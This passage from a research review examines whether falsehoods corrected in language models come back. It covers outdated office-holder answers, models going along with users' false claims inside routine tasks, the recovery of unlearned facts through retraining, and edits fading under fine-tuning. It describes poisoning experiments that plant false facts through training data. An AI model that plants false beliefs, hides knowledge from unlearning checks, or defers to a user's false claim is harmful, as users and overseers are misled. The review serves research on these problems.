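A model that names a former chief executive may never have learned who the successor was, or it may have learned both names and still give the older one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tried to separate these cases. They used Wikidata, a public database, to collect 8,746 changes of office-holder among heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They asked four open models each question in two forms, one without a date ("Who is the CEO of this company?") and one with a date from the successor's time in office ("As of this date, who was the CEO?").

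They counted a conflict only if the model preferred the older name when the question omitted the date and the newer name when the question included it. They also kept a record only if the newer name's average log-probability per token was at least −3 with the date included. Without this filter, a model would appear to have few conflicts if it had simply learned few recent facts.

The filter kept 28% of the records for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 66% for Llama-3.1-8B. Among the records it kept, the conflict rate was 4.1% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 7.1% for a 7-billion-weight Qwen, 8.5% for Mistral-7B and 10.3% for Llama. The filter's threshold was a log-probability of −3 per token, or a probability of about 5%, so a three-token name could pass with a total probability of only about 0.01%. That is a loose standard for having learned a fact, but Hossain and colleagues also tried stricter and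 looser thresholds, and the models stayed in the same order.

These conflicts account for only a small share of the outdated answers. Each model preferred the older name in 53 to 54% of all records, or roughly 4,700 cases. Conflicts that passed the filter made up about 600 of these cases (13%) for Llama and about 100 (2%) for the smallest Qwen. In the rest, the model either failed the filter or preferred the older name even with the date.

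In the conflict cases, adding a date prefix to the question restored the newer name 61 to 81% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how well dates work in general, because the researchers had selected these cases based on how the model responded to a dated question. Across all records, the date made the newer name only about 9 to 20% more likely per token.

A developer would also struggle to find the conflicts without already knowing the right answers. Hossain and colleagues trained a classifier to detect them from a model's activations, but it scored between 0.47 and 0.66, where guessing scores 0.5.

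Cues such as a writing style shared by the false documents might bring back a corrected falsehood, though a date can't do this for a claim that was never true. In the closest test of this, Tian and Rizoiu instructed models to use the planted capital, and the corrected poisoned models did so more often than the clean controls.

### Tasks that leave no room for a correction

Sometimes a model repeats a falsehood because the user has just stated it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, collected 300 false claims and gave each one to eight models, both alone and within a routine request that included some background, a required format, and an instruction discouraging unrequested comments. A judge model classified each reply as correcting the claim or going along with it.

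| Model | Corrected the claim alone | Corrected the claim within a task | Share of corrections lost within a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
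| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

These rates may overstate how often models go along with false claims in ordinary work. The researchers wrote up to ten versions of each request and reported how many tries it took before a model went along with the claim, so a single failure in several tries may have been enough to count. A model that doesn't mention an error is also partly following the instruction it was given.

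Chen and colleagues argue that the models still detected the error. In 134 pairs of prompts for Qwen3.5-9B, the activations at the false claim were almost identical in both settings, and claims that were surprising to the model on their own were also surprising within a task. This is weak evidence, because the same words tend to produce similar activations whether or not the model detects an error.

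Another experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers computed the average difference between the model's activations when it corrected claims and when it went along with them, then added this vector to its activations during the tasks. Qwen3.5-9B then corrected 58.2% of the claims, up from none. The vector can't have supplied the individual facts, because the same one worked for many claims.

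Nobody had planted these falsehoods in training, so the study doesn't test whether a corrected one returns. It does suggest another possible explanation when a corrected model repeats the old claim in a briefing or a letter. The model may still favor the truth but fail to correct a false claim in the prompt. Testers can rule this out by keeping the falsehood out of the prompt and giving the same task to a control model that was never trained on it.

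Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire prompts met both conditions. None of the prompts contained the claim about arson arrests, but models trained on the false posts included it in seven of nine public briefings, while the two control groups never did. The claim must therefore have come from training. Those models had received no later correction, though, so it is still unknown whether asking for a briefing would bring the claim back after a correction.

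### Relearning some facts to recover others

Further fine-tuning is a stronger test because it changes the weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a version of this test in which retraining can't teach the model the answers it is tested on. They took facts where knowing one doesn't help in guessing another, such as the years of different twentieth-century events, and applied an unlearning method to all of them. They then retrained the model, Llama 3 8B, on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. If it answers more of those correctly than it would by guessing, it must still have stored some of them.

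They summarised the result as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

with both accuracies measured on the 157 facts after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods they tried. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions raise it somewhat, but most of the supposedly removed facts had come back.

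One of the three methods is close to a correction in reverse, because it trains the model on false answers to displace a true one. The true answers returned after retraining on other facts, which suggests that a corrected falsehood might return in the same way. But this method trains on every wrong option for each question, while corrective data repeat a single right answer. It also lowered accuracy less than the other two methods before the retraining.

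Facts learned in fine-tuning were harder to recover. Deeb and Roger taught the model birth years for invented people and then tried to remove that knowledge. For two of the three removal methods, including training on false answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100%, that is barely above the 31% accuracy of a model that had never learned the birth years. This was only one dataset, but most experiments on planted falsehoods also plant them in a short stage after pretraining, so their results may make falsehoods learned in pretraining look easier to remove than they are.

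Deeb and Roger also checked that their test can detect hidden facts. They taught a model birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide them, so the facts were still present. Accuracy on them fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. They warn that the test could still miss facts hidden one by one in separate parts of the network. Correcting a single claim might hide it in that way.

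Later papers disagree about how closely the retraining text must resemble the removed material. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), 1,000 general instruction examples were enough to bring removed knowledge back in most of the models. *BLUR* (2025) reports that all the harmless text tested had some effect, and that the effect was larger when the text overlapped more with the removed content. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a small number of related examples restored the knowledge completely, while unrelated examples failed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of the relearning to syntax. That might explain part of the disagreement, since text on another subject can still share sentence patterns with the removed material.

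A model can also appear to resist relearning because it no longer works properly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes retraining 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Versions made with two related methods regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on questions about hazardous biology and computer security. Of the versions that regained little, some had barely changed during unlearning, and others had got worse at everything.

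Nobody appears to have run a relearning test on corrected falsehoods. Researchers could train a model on false capitals for 12 countries, correct them all, retrain it on eight of the false ones and ask it about the other four. They would have to give the same retraining and questions to a control model not previously trained on the false capitals, because training on eight false capitals might teach any model to give wrong capitals in general.

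### When the correction fades

Later training can weaken a corrected answer even if the old claim doesn't return. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) replaced 50 true facts with false ones, mostly in GPT-2 XL, using ROME, MEMIT, another editing method and fine-tuning of a single layer. The true facts stand in for the old claims, and the false ones for the corrections. Wen and Zhang then fine-tuned the edited models on other text, after removing every passage that shared a keyword with the edited facts.

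The edited facts faded more than facts the model had learned in pretraining, and the original answer rarely replaced them. After a ROME edit, the model named Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 with a probability of 99.2%. The true answer, Microsoft, had fallen below 0.1%. During fine-tuning on web text, the probabilities changed as follows:

| Passes through the fine-tuning text | Apple (edited answer) | Intel |
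|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 29.7% | 17.9% |
| 0.8 | 12.6% | 18.3% |
| 1.2 | 4.9% | 17.0% |

Microsoft was not among the three most likely answers at any of these points. Wen and Zhang conclude that ROME erases the original fact well, but Microsoft's absence from the top three answers can't establish that. Holmov and colleagues later used a mask to restore many original facts.

Apple began at least 6.9 units ahead of Microsoft on the logarithmic scale, but it stopped being the top answer before the model had gone through the text once. On average, the edited answers started with probabilities above 99% and the untouched facts at around 60%, yet the untouched facts lasted better. Wen and Zhang suggest that pretraining makes facts durable by presenting them in many different ways, whereas an edit often depends on one layer or one phrasing. The size of a margin is therefore informative only if we also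 know how the model acquired it.

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) compared 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method, and found that the damage from fine-tuning varies greatly. With 1,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, full fine-tuning on reasoning questions lowered the edits' success rate only from 99.1% to 98.7%. With 1,000 edits by a newer method, AlphaEdit, in Llama 2, fine-tuning with LoRA lowered the success rate from 93.2% to 50.5%.

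When an edit fails, the model may return to its original answer, as it did in one example, or give a different one. In another example, an edit changed a man's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London. Edits to common words such as "English" and "piano" tended to last, while edits to rare terms tended to disappear.

For their second set of facts, an edit succeeds if the model finds the edited answer more likely than the original. AlphaEdit's success rate in Llama 2 fell from 99.1% to 52.4% after fine-tuning, so the original was again at least as likely as the edit in almost half of the cases. But a model with no preference between the two would score about 50%, so fine-tuning may have weakened the edit without bringing the original back. The exact figures may also be unreliable, because the published table gives the same values for two different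 tests of one Llama 2 model.

This suggests that a model might forget a correction and then give a third answer rather than the original falsehood. A quiz that counts only true answers would wrongly record this as a relapse.

### Corrected answers that lasted

Tian and Rizoiu ran the only experiment that clearly plants falsehoods, corrects them with text and then trains the model on unrelated text. The corrected answers held through 512,000 further tokens, so they held up better than research on unlearning and editing would suggest. One reason may be that the correction supplied a replacement answer, which unlearning often does not.

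The truth also had an advantage in that experiment because the models had learned the real capitals in pretraining, long before the false ones. The correction therefore restored a well-supported fact. When the falsehood comes from pretraining, the correction is the newer and less established claim. Wen and Zhang's results suggest that such a correction could fade sooner, particularly if the model learns it from a few similar sentences.
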